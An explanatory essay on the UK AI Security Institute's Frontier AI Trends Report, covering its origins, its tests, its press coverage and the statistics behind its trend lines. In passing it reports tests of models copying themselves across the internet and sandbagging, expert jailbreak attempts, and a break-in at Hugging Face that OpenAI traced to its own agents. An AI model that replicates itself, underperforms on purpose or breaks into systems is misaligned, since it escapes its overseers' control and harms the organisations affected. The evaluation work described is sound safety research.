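# Public trend reports on frontier AI capabilities: why government evaluators publish them, how they are made, and what they leave out

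## What a capability trend report is and where it came from

A capability trend report is a recurring publication that shows how artificial intelligence (AI) test results change across many models and over time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. AISI tests the most capable AI models, some of them before release, so it has evidence that the public does not. The report presents part of that evidence as average scores arranged by date. It omits the models' names and the details of the most hazardous tests.

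### The institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces its origin to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, recalls in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) that the department employed only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023.

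World leaders met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit and concluded, as Ilott and Leung recall in *Our First Year*, that powerful AI could do serious and even catastrophic harm. The institute, first called the AI Safety Institute, dates its founding to the same month. At the summit, eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety tests. Hogarth links that agreement to the companies' later willingness to submit unreleased models for testing. By May 2024 his team had more than 30 technical researchers.

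Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said "security" was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's remit would not cover bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

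It is less clear how much this changed in practice. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. The Trends Report keeps the test areas AISI listed in May 2024 almost unchanged, along with some topics few readers would guess from the new name, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not set rules for the companies whose models it tests. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI wants to contribute expertise to common standards rather than mandate requirements for developers.

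### What AISI tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 may be far behind it two years later. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to try to prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or screening its answers before the user sees them.

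AISI's evaluations differ a lot between fields. In cyber security, models search code for weaknesses and work through a "cyber range", a mock computer network where they must find a series of hidden text snippets, each marking a step in an attack. In chemistry and biology, AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. It also asks models to write instructions for laboratory procedures and to troubleshoot experiments, sometimes from a photograph of the equipment.

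Tests of autonomy measure how much a model can do without human help. Models attempt software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and simplified pieces of AI research. They also attempt some of the steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power. AISI groups these self-copying tests under loss of control, together with tests for "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming in a test.

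To test safeguards, AISI's own experts pose as attackers. They look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer many kinds of forbidden requests, and record how many hours of work it took. To study effects on society, AISI runs surveys and randomised trials, for instance to learn whether a conversation with a chatbot shifts people's political views.

For some of these tests, developers give AISI access to a model before its public release (pre-deployment access). AISI uses the developer's programming interface to test a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. The checkpoint may have different safeguards from the version the public later receives. AISI also tests models after deployment, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

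### Neighbouring kinds of publication

Three other publications cover much of the same ground as a trend report, and a newcomer can easily confuse them with it.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes one of its own models, including the tests it ran and their results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 is an example. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes from it an estimate that AI had made AI research at least 1.5 times faster. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A system card may be detailed, but the company that writes it also sells the model.

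An evaluator's report on one model comes from an outside tester. On 1 December 2026, AISI published one on two closely related OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that the models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network. Readers learn which models AISI tested and on what kind of task, but not how other companies' models would have done, because AISI had not yet run them.

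A review of the scientific literature draws together existing research. The best example is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out on 3 February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it, and more than 100 experts took part, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

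In a trend report, by contrast, one evaluator gives many models the same tests, or tests similar enough to compare, and orders the scores by the date of each model. It repeats this as new models appear. The comparison over time is essential, but the models need not be anonymous. AISI names no model in the Trends Report. In a July 2026 post, however, it measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the frontier and how that distance has changed. The post named two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

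The distinction is not strict, because the Trends Report relies on external data for its chapter on open models and cites other researchers' work in several places. Still, most of its numbers come from tests that AISI ran itself, which is the main reason to read it alongside a literature review.

### Before December 2025

On the day it published its first trends report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until then it had shared its results primarily within government and with AI companies.

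The public had seen some of AISI's results. In May 2024 AISI published its first technical post, with headline results from tests it had run the month before on publicly available models. It found that even basic jailbreaks could bypass the models' safeguards. In the progress report of the same day, Hogarth mentioned that AISI had also tested a frontier model before its release, but he did not name the model or give a result. Two fuller accounts followed at the end of that year, covering joint pre-deployment evaluations with AISI's American counterpart of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). During 2025 AISI also published RepliBench, a public benchmark for self-replication, and papers on methods.

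An outside reader could therefore see how a particular model performed on a particular date, or study how AISI builds a test. It was much harder to tell from these pieces whether models were improving, and how fast, because that requires results from the same tests at several dates. AISI shared most of those results only with its partners.

AISI still used the results. It told companies about weaknesses in their safeguards so that they could fix them. It also ran exercises and briefings for national security partners and other parts of government, according to a retrospective by its then director (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). Beaumont writes that the Trends Report gave hard numbers for the capabilities of advanced AI "for the first time". This slightly overstates what was new, since there were already results for named models a year earlier, but the report was the first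 to cover many models over several years.

### The report of 18 December 2025

The publication record for *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) lists more than sixty authors. The report draws on two years of tests, from November 2023 onwards, of more than 30 AI systems. Almost all are large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, which learns from very large amounts of text. AISI chose frontier models that people were likely to use in high-stakes settings, and added open models where they helped show how capabilities spread.

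The models were released between 2022 and October 2025. Since AISI did not exist in 2022, it must have tested the earliest ones well after their release. It plots each model by release date, so two years of testing produce a curve that covers almost four years.

AISI's chapters cover agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf), chemistry and biology, cyber security, safeguards, loss of control, effects on society, and the gap between open and closed models. Overall, AISI found rapid improvement in every domain it tested.

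The tests of cyber skills, scientific knowledge and autonomy fit the report's title best, because AISI gave them to successive generations of models. Some of the other findings are not trends in the strict sense. The figures on using AI for emotional support come from a single survey of 2,028 people in the UK, which can show how common this is but not whether it is growing. The main chart on persuasion arranges models by the computing power used to train them, not by date. The headline result on safeguards compares just two models, released six months apart.

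AISI says the report is not a forecast, does not compare particular models or developers, and should not be read as a full review of the literature. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the report makes no policy recommendations and does not assess the risks of AI in the real world today, since the results come from controlled tests.

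The limits on forecasting and comparison are harder to keep than they sound. AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and readers who see a doubling time will almost inevitably project it forward. AISI partly encouraged this in its post that day, which said that the trends might not continue but that people must take seriously the possibility that they will. AISI also compared developers in the chapter on safeguards, showing that some companies' models resist attack far better than others', but it did not name the companies.

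### The series since then

AISI wrote in the report that it aimed to publish regular editions. The government's press release was firmer, describing it as "now becoming a regular publication". Neither gave an interval, so AISI has not missed a deadline. But no second edition had appeared by 4 December 2026, two weeks before the first edition's anniversary. AISI's list of posts in late November contained none, and web pages it published on 30 November and 2 December still carried a banner inviting visitors to read the first. The series is therefore missing more than a year of new models.

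In the meantime, AISI has published trends one topic at a time. In May 2026 it revisited the length of cyber tasks and found that it was doubling faster than before; ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* gives the February doubling time as under five months. The July post on open-weight models was also a partial update. AISI found that in cyber security, recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It used its own tests for this, whereas the Trends Report had relied on outside data for general capabilities. On 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.

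Two days before that, a letter came out in which AISI's directors had briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks. Burnham had asked the institute to make it public, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) went further than the Trends Report. In it, de Zoete and Burnikell judged, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them, as quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI had deliberately kept such views about the future out of the Trends Report.

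The single-topic posts are more current than an annual report could be, and a reader interested in cyber security has lost little from not having a second edition. Other fields are less well covered. AISI's list of posts contains no successor to the 2025 curves for chemistry and biology, and its two biology posts from October 2026 cover filtering training data and whether coding agents can rebuild specialist biological tools.

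## Why a government publishes its measurements, and whether the aims are met

Until December 2025, the British government mostly kept AISI's results to itself and its partners. It gave several reasons for publishing more, and some of those aims are much easier to meet than others.

### The stated aims

In the factsheet that came with the Trends Report, the UK government said it was publishing to strengthen transparency, improve public understanding and shape responsible debate about AI. It also wanted government, industry and researchers to share one evidence base. In the press release, it also stressed the aim of replacing speculation with evidence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, both contrasted the two in their statements.

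AISI's website once gave "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models. When the institute changed its name in February 2025, it replaced this with keeping the public "safe and secure", according to Politico, as quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. In December 2025 the government again promised transparency, but of a limited kind. Readers of the Trends Report can see how the technology is developing, but not which company released a poorly protected model, so they cannot hold that company to account.

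Like the Trends Report, the International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, as the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) notes. This restraint is sensible, because it is harder to accuse an evaluator of bending its results to suit a policy if it does not propose one. Still, the Trends Report comes close to policy. The UK government wrote in the factsheet that it would use the findings to inform policy decisions. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary by the trade association for British technology companies, lists things that AISI suggests "we will need", including safeguards that keep up with capabilities and rigorous independent evaluations. These are in effect recommendations, though they are too general to commit anyone to anything, and the call for evaluations describes AISI's own job.

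### The case for publishing

None of these aims explains why a government should publish its results when it could brief ministers in private. The government has not set out a formal argument for this, but its aims seem to assume one with four premises:

1. Citizens and legislators have to make decisions about AI.
2. The evaluator knows things that they need for those decisions and cannot learn elsewhere.
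3. Publishing what the evaluator knows improves the decisions.
4. The gain is greater than any harm that publication does.

Legislators have decisions to make about AI. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, complained in 2026 that it had yet to do so. Parliament would have to vote on such a law. On 4 September 2026, in a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had prompted the letter. OpenAI had traced the break-in to its own AI agents.

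Citizens decide less directly, as voters, but they also face practical choices. In the week of Burnham's warning, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. It is hard to judge this advice without some idea of what AI systems can do.

Publishing results lets Parliament see them without anyone having to arrange a private briefing. Peter Kyle, when he was technology secretary, promised in a 2025 letter to keep both Houses updated on AISI's work. But the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director on 7 September that it had asked for a meeting in July, and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week. The letter gives only the committee's side, and one slow reply does not show a pattern. Even so, a committee that has to wait almost two months for a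 meeting to be confirmed is better off if it can read the results online.

The claim that the evaluator has special knowledge is partly true. AISI has access to some models before release, keeps private question sets, and has run similar tests on several years of models. But anyone with enough money can test a model that is already on sale, and developers publish a good deal about their own models. AISI itself had to rely on outside data for its estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months.

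AISI's knowledge also depends on what companies choose to show it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister about this in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. An evaluator without the newest model may know less about it than the developer's own staff, and possibly less than its customers. AISI probably has the greatest advantage in assessing the strength of safeguards, where its attackers work with the developers, and in comparing models across companies and years, which no developer can do with access only to its own models.

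### Acting before there is proof

Even well-informed decision-makers have to choose when to act, a difficulty the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can improve quickly and unexpectedly, while good evidence of harm takes time to collect. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for proof, the harm may already have happened or become impossible to prevent. Leung expressed a similar worry to The Star in May 2026, saying that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond to it.

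Trend data can help because capability usually comes before harm. Criminals cannot use a model to carry out an attack until some model can do the work. In December 2025 the government reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent. Anyone who took those figures seriously had most of a year to prepare before the rise in attacks that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, later described to MPs. He said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

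This is only one example, and it is hard to interpret. The count of attacks depends on what victims notice and report, and the test scores could not show whether or when attacks would increase. The government had acknowledged the limits of the scores when it wrote that the report was not an assessment of real-world risks.

Trends may also give no useful warning of some risks. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that signs of recursive self-improvement might become available only once the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays Politico. If so, waiting for clear evidence would mean waiting too long. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, because a lack of evidence never counts against it. One way to limit the problem is to agree beforehand which results would call for which response.

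By itself, the dilemma is an argument for measuring early rather than for publishing. It supports publication only if people outside government have to accept the burden of acting before there is proof. With AI they usually do. Companies would have to delay products, firms would have to pay for better security, and Parliament would have to pass laws against a harm most voters had not yet seen.

### Promotion, hype and competition

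A ministry that reports on its own institute has a reason to make both look good. The government wrote openly in the factsheet that it wanted to highlight AISI's "world‑leading technical work" and give the public "visible proof" of the UK's commitment to responsible AI. In the press release, it called AISI the world's flagship state-backed evaluation body. Leung, who vouched for the strength of the evidence in the same release, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to AISI's website.

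The results do not read like advertising. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and found that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. The government repeated in the press release that every system remained vulnerable. The wish to promote seems to have affected the emphasis more than the content. AISI's report presents the growth in capabilities before safeguards, as techUK's summary shows. The government put safeguards first and added that "huge strides" were being made.

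AISI's letter of November 2026 was far gloomier about safety techniques, but that does not prove the institute is independent, because alarming findings can make its work look necessary. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget had just put another £500 million into a package that covered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing. Good news can also benefit the ministry, so the tone of a finding is little evidence of whether it is honest. Readers can be confident of its honesty only if someone else can check the results.

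Publicity about capabilities may also do harm, even when the numbers are right. A chart of rapid improvement may serve as free advertising for AI companies, encourage investors, or persuade governments that they must build such systems before their rivals do. Leaving out names helps here, because companies cannot use the results to advertise how they rank. Developers also advertise their own scores when they release a model, so an average that AISI publishes months later probably adds little to the excitement.

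Competition between countries is harder to dismiss. After the November letter, Tom Ough, whom The Week quotes, took the warning seriously, and part of his response on UnHerd was to argue that Britain could close some of the gap with America and China if it backed open-weight models and built many more data centres. He is only one commentator, and many people wanted more data centres long before AISI published anything. But his article shows that readers can draw opposite lessons from the same evidence, and that a government cannot control which they draw.

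Publishing test questions about dangerous pathogens would be far riskier than publishing average scores. An average score that doesn't name the models gives an attacker very little. A report as aggregated as AISI's therefore does little harm, and the case for publishing it depends mainly on whether it improves anyone's decisions.

### From the report to the newspapers

Most people who heard of the Trends Report did so through the press. The coverage in December 2025 varied a good deal, and much of it closely followed the government's account.

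Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* and CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* both led with safeguards, as the government's press release had. Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI* reprinted the opening of the press release almost word for word. The Guardian's headline that day, as listed in the references of an encyclopaedia entry called *AI Security Institute*, was about the third of UK citizens who had used AI for emotional support. The press release had not mentioned this finding, so the Guardian's reporter, Dan Milmo, must have taken it from the report or from another briefing.

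None of these headlines mentioned AISI's main finding, that capabilities were improving rapidly in every domain it tested. Neither the trade press headline nor the Guardian's was false, but a reader could come away from the first thinking that AI was becoming safer, and from the second that it was becoming a companion.

In the Trends Report, AISI described expert-level cyber tasks as typically requiring over 10 years of human experience. The press release changed this to "up to 10 years", which, taken literally, would include a task that a person could do after one year. The change makes the model's achievement sound smaller, while the rest of the press release emphasises how fast models are improving, so it was more likely a slip than a deliberate choice. Computer Weekly and CIR Magazine both repeated the press release's wording.

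The description of the headline safeguards figure also changed in press coverage. When AISI compared two models, its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak in the newer one. The government's press release described this as an increase "between model generations". Computer Weekly described it as an increase "across multiple model generations", which suggests a steady trend, although AISI had compared only two models. The magazine also attributed to AISI the claim that huge strides were being made, but that phrase was the ministry's own praise in the press release.

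None of these errors is large, but they show that the aim of replacing speculation with evidence can fail at the first step, when a press office summarises the evidence. They are also a reason to publish the full report. If the government had issued only a press release, nobody outside government could have noticed that "over" had become "up to".

Coverage of a report shows that it reached people, but not that they understood AI better afterwards. To find out, the government could survey a sample of people before and after an edition appears, asking what they think AI systems can do.

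### Who cited the institute's findings

Politicians and officials did use AISI's work in the months that followed, in several different ways.

Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a House of Lords exchange on 26 January 2026 in which a minister said that AISI's findings would inform the existing regulators. A peer then quoted AISI's warning that, in the worst case, people could suffer a "catastrophic, irreversible" loss of control over advanced AI. The peer relied on AISI's authority rather than its data, because the warning was about what might happen and the peer could have made the same point without any of AISI's measurements.

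The most practical use of the measurements came in April, in an open letter to business leaders from the technology secretary and the security minister. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. According to the trade journalist Tom Quinn, the ministers cited AISI's tests, which by then showed cyber capabilities doubling every four months, and urged firms to adopt official security guidance and use the National Cyber Security Centre's services. The measurement supported specific advice to people who could act on it, which is very close to what the government said it wanted.

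The example has limits. The figure came from newer tests than those in the Trends Report, so it is better evidence for the value of frequent measurement than for the value of that edition. The ministers had another reason to write when they did, because Anthropic had just presented Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Quinn treats that presentation as the occasion for the letter. It is also unknown how many firms improved their security after reading the letter.

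In May the government announced an agreement with Australia on AI security. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) cites new AISI research on cyberattacks as a sign that the work is urgent, and says the institute's research "continues to inform UK policymaking". The two governments had already agreed by then, so the research served to justify the pact in public. It may also have influenced the negotiations, but the announcement gives no example of a policy that the research changed.

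### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's most prominent intervention was a four-page letter to Burnham from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, dated 29 November 2026. AISI and Downing Street published it the next day, while Burnham was appearing before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Because of this, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote, recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times. They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows those techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to UA.News, they also noted that several authorities and AI companies had warned that the technology might already be crossing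 safety thresholds.

The directors conclude that AI capabilities could outpace human control and that significant harm might follow. They "remain highly uncertain" of this judgement, and they claim only that these things could happen. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, adds that progress could also slow down.

Some of the evidence behind the letter seems to have come from the companies. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. It says many of the figures were the developers' internal estimates, such as Anthropic's estimate that in August 2026 its Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of its research tasks. The magazine may have confused the letter with the primer, so its account should be treated with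 caution, but Anthropic had itself published that figure in September. On the question that worried Burnham most, therefore, AISI may have contributed its judgement of the evidence more than its own private measurements.

Burnham read the directors' conclusion aloud to the committee, including the words "highly uncertain". His own language was stronger. He said that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", and The Week also quotes him as saying "we're at the tipping point". Downing Street's written account includes the tipping point warning but not the directors' uncertainty, which ITPro and UA.News also left out. This repeated the December pattern, this time with a qualification about the future instead of a number.

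Burnham also told the committee that this was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He wrote to its members about AI the same day (Burnham (2026), in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

He then proposed four principles for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
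- **Transparency:** Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn about the risks.
- **Independent verification:** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these in a "Manchester Compact", but accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

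### Use and influence

Burnham publicly used the letter, quoting it in Parliament and having it published. It is much less certain whether it changed his decision. Showing that would require evidence that he would have acted differently without it, such as an earlier draft of his plans or an account from someone who was present when he decided.

Burnham's views on AI clearly changed during 2026. In the summer, before Burnham took office, the journalist Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. In July the Financial Times, quoted in The Week, called it a "largely peripheral" issue for him. By the end of November he was promising to put it at the top of the G20 agenda.

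But much else happened in those months. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, wrote to Burnham to call for an international treaty on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. In the week before the letter, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, though the investigation was continuing. Ough says the attack and the letter together got Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

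The dates are another reason not to give the letter too much credit. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis about the pace of AI progress on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. The Budget had already set aside the extra money. Downing Street mentions his conversations with AISI "over recent days", so the institute may well have influenced him before its directors put anything in writing. The letter probably did more to shape how, and perhaps when, he explained his position than to change his mind.

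The letter is a poor test of whether publication improves decisions, because Burnham would have received it even if it had never been published. If it influenced him, that is an argument for having a capable institute that briefs the prime minister. Publishing it helped other people by letting MPs read what he was relying on and letting anyone compare "highly uncertain" with "dangerous tipping point".

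AISI's evidence bears most directly on the decision whether to regulate the companies by law, but its effect on that decision is hard to see. Downing Street's announcement of 30 November contains no commitment to the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that this was not enough. He thought AI companies were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that the UK should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

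Influence may be easier to trace in the G20 talks. Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. If governments adopt some of them, readers can compare the final text with AISI's proposals.

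## How test results are combined into a trend line

Politicians and newspapers usually quote AISI's results as single percentages, such as 50 per cent on apprentice-level cyber tasks. AISI produces each percentage in several steps, losing some information at each one. The invented example below shows these steps.

### From ten attempts to one score

Suppose AISI gives a new model 16 cyber tasks. In each task, the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a computer can check whether it succeeded. Language models choose their words partly at random, which means that the same model may solve a task once and fail the next time. To allow for this, the AI Security Institute normally repeated each task ten times per model in the Trends Report. The path from there to a chart is as follows:

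1. The model attempts each task ten times.
2. AISI works out a success rate for each task. Three successes in ten attempts give 0.3.
3. It takes the mean of these rates over all the tasks, which is the model's score.
4. It plots the score at the date when the developer first released the model.
5. It draws a stepped line through the highest scores so far.

In the example, the model solves eight of the tasks in 8 out of 10 attempts (a success rate of 0.8) and the other eight in 2 out of 10 (a success rate of 0.2). Its score is 0.50.

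Very different models could get the same score. One might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the rest, while another solves every task half the time. The difference matters to an attacker, who may need only one success. For example, a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on eight easier tasks and 20 per cent of the time on eight harder ones would score 50 per cent. If the attempts are independent, it has an 89 per cent chance of solving a given harder task at least once in ten tries, so an attacker who tries each task ten times could expect it to solve almost all 16. The model would be less useful to a company that needed reliable results, because even on an easier task it would succeed in all ten attempts only about one time in nine.

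The average also does not show which tasks the model failed. If one task is much more dangerous than the others, a reader of the chart cannot tell whether the model can do it.

### The standard error

AISI could have written 16 different tasks to test the same skill, and the model would probably have scored a little higher or lower on them. The standard error estimates the size of this variation. AISI calculates it as:

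standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the task success rates, which measures how widely they spread around their mean, and n is the number of tasks.

In the example, every success rate is 0.3 away from the mean, so each squared distance is 0.09 and the 16 tasks add up to 1.44. Dividing 1.44 by 15 (one less than the number of tasks, the usual correction for a sample) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.31. Dividing this by √16, which is 4, gives a standard error of about 0.08. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 0.35 to 0.65. AISI's charts show standard errors, so their bars cover only about half that range.

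AISI does better than much of the field by reporting standard errors. Researchers have mostly reported scores without them, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for analysing evaluations. AISI also avoids a common mistake by averaging the ten attempts at each task before it calculates the error. Treating all 160 attempts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.04, which is far too small, because ten attempts at one task provide little evidence of how the model would do on another.

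For the same reason, AISI gains little from repeating a task many more times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which task difficulty is evenly spread. By the paper's formula, five attempts per task reduce the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by 53 per cent compared with a single attempt, ten reduce it by 60 per cent, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than 67 per cent. AISI has since gone down to five attempts for newer models, which should reduce precision only slightly. It would need more tasks to shrink the error much further.

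### When tasks resemble each other

AISI's formula treats each task as an independent observation. Miller, who wrote his paper at Anthropic, explains that treating tasks this way overstates the evidence when they are not independent. If several tasks are near copies of each other, a model that solves one will probably solve the rest, so together they provide little more evidence than a single task.

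Suppose the 16 tasks are four families of four near-identical tasks, and the model has a success rate of 0.8 in two families and 0.2 in the other two. There are then only four independent observations. Their standard deviation is 0.35, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of about 0.17, more than twice the original figure. The 95 per cent interval widens to about 0.16 to 0.84. Even this is too narrow, because the multiplier of 1.96 suits only large samples.

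Miller's formula for clustered standard errors gives a similar answer. It starts with the square of the ordinary standard error, which is 0.006 here. For every pair of tasks in the same family, it then adds the product of their distances from the mean, divided by the square of the number of tasks. Miller counts each pair in both orders, which gives 48 pairs that together add 0.017. The square root of the total is 0.15, slightly lower than 0.17 because the formula does not correct for having so few families.

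Miller also measured the effect of clustering on results from Anthropic's models. Correcting for it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The correction almost doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, but raised it by only about 10 per cent on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction can therefore be large or trivial, and working out which requires the results for individual tasks.

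Unlike its readers, AISI has those results, and it also has suitable methods. According to its list of posts, it released HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluations with a hierarchical structure, in May 2025. A year later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling tasks, and attempts within them. This is an improvement, but it would still fail to account for families of similar tasks unless AISI resampled whole families at a time.

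Error bars can also make a real difference between two models look like chance. Suppose a newer model scores exactly 0.1 higher than the old one on each of the 16 tasks. Its overall score is 0.60 instead of 0.50, and the two error bars overlap. But the newer model did better on every task, which is strong evidence that it is more capable. For this reason, Miller recommends comparing models task by task, which AISI can do but its readers can't.

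### The best-so-far line

A best-so-far line rises when a model beats every earlier score and otherwise stays flat. If models released in January, May and September score 30, 50 and 45 per cent, the line rises to 50 per cent in May and stays there after the September release, because that model scored lower.

Plotting the best result so far is a sensible choice for a government preparing for misuse, because criminals will want the most capable model they can get. The line shows much less about the typical model or the gaps between developers. It also cannot fall, however badly later models do, so its upward direction is not evidence of progress. The size of the steps and the time between them are more informative. When a chart has several lines, such as one for each level of difficulty, they may describe different models at the same date.

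A model that AISI never tested cannot raise the line. AISI warned that the Trends Report might not include all recent models. If the strongest model is missing, the line is too low until AISI tests another that is just as capable. The model that Anthropic reportedly withheld in September 2026 may be one such model.

Luck has the opposite effect and raises the line, because the highest of several scores is more likely to be a lucky one. Suppose five models all have the same true success rates as the model in the example. With ten attempts per task, chance would give each score an error of about three points. The highest of the five scores would be about 54 per cent on average, although each model's true score is 50. The effect is small compared with the rises AISI found, but it could easily produce a small step in the line.

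### Scores relative to experts

AISI reported models' scores on its science questions relative to an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same questions. The specialists had doctorates in relevant fields or equivalent professional experience. AISI made the questions difficult on purpose, and the specialists correctly answered 38 per cent of the biology questions and 48 per cent of the chemistry questions.

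The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models outscored the experts in biology by up to 60 per cent. That figure is relative to the experts' score of 38 per cent, not a gain of 60 percentage points, which would put the models at 98 per cent. The chart in the PDF version of the report sets the expert score to 1.0, so a model that is 60 per cent better scores 1.6. Multiplying 38 per cent by 1.6 gives about 61 per cent correct, which means the best model still got roughly two questions in five wrong.

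Scores relative to experts are hard to compare between subjects. A model that answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly in both biology and chemistry would score 60 per cent above the experts in biology but only 27 per cent above them in chemistry. The highest possible relative score also differs, at 163 per cent above the experts in biology and 108 per cent above them in chemistry.

The result also depends on how well AISI measured the experts. If a different group of biologists had scored 43 per cent, the same model would have been only about 41 per cent better than them. A relative score is still useful, because few readers could judge whether 61 per cent is good on a test they haven't seen. It would be more useful with the percentage of correct answers beside it.

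### The findings of December 2025

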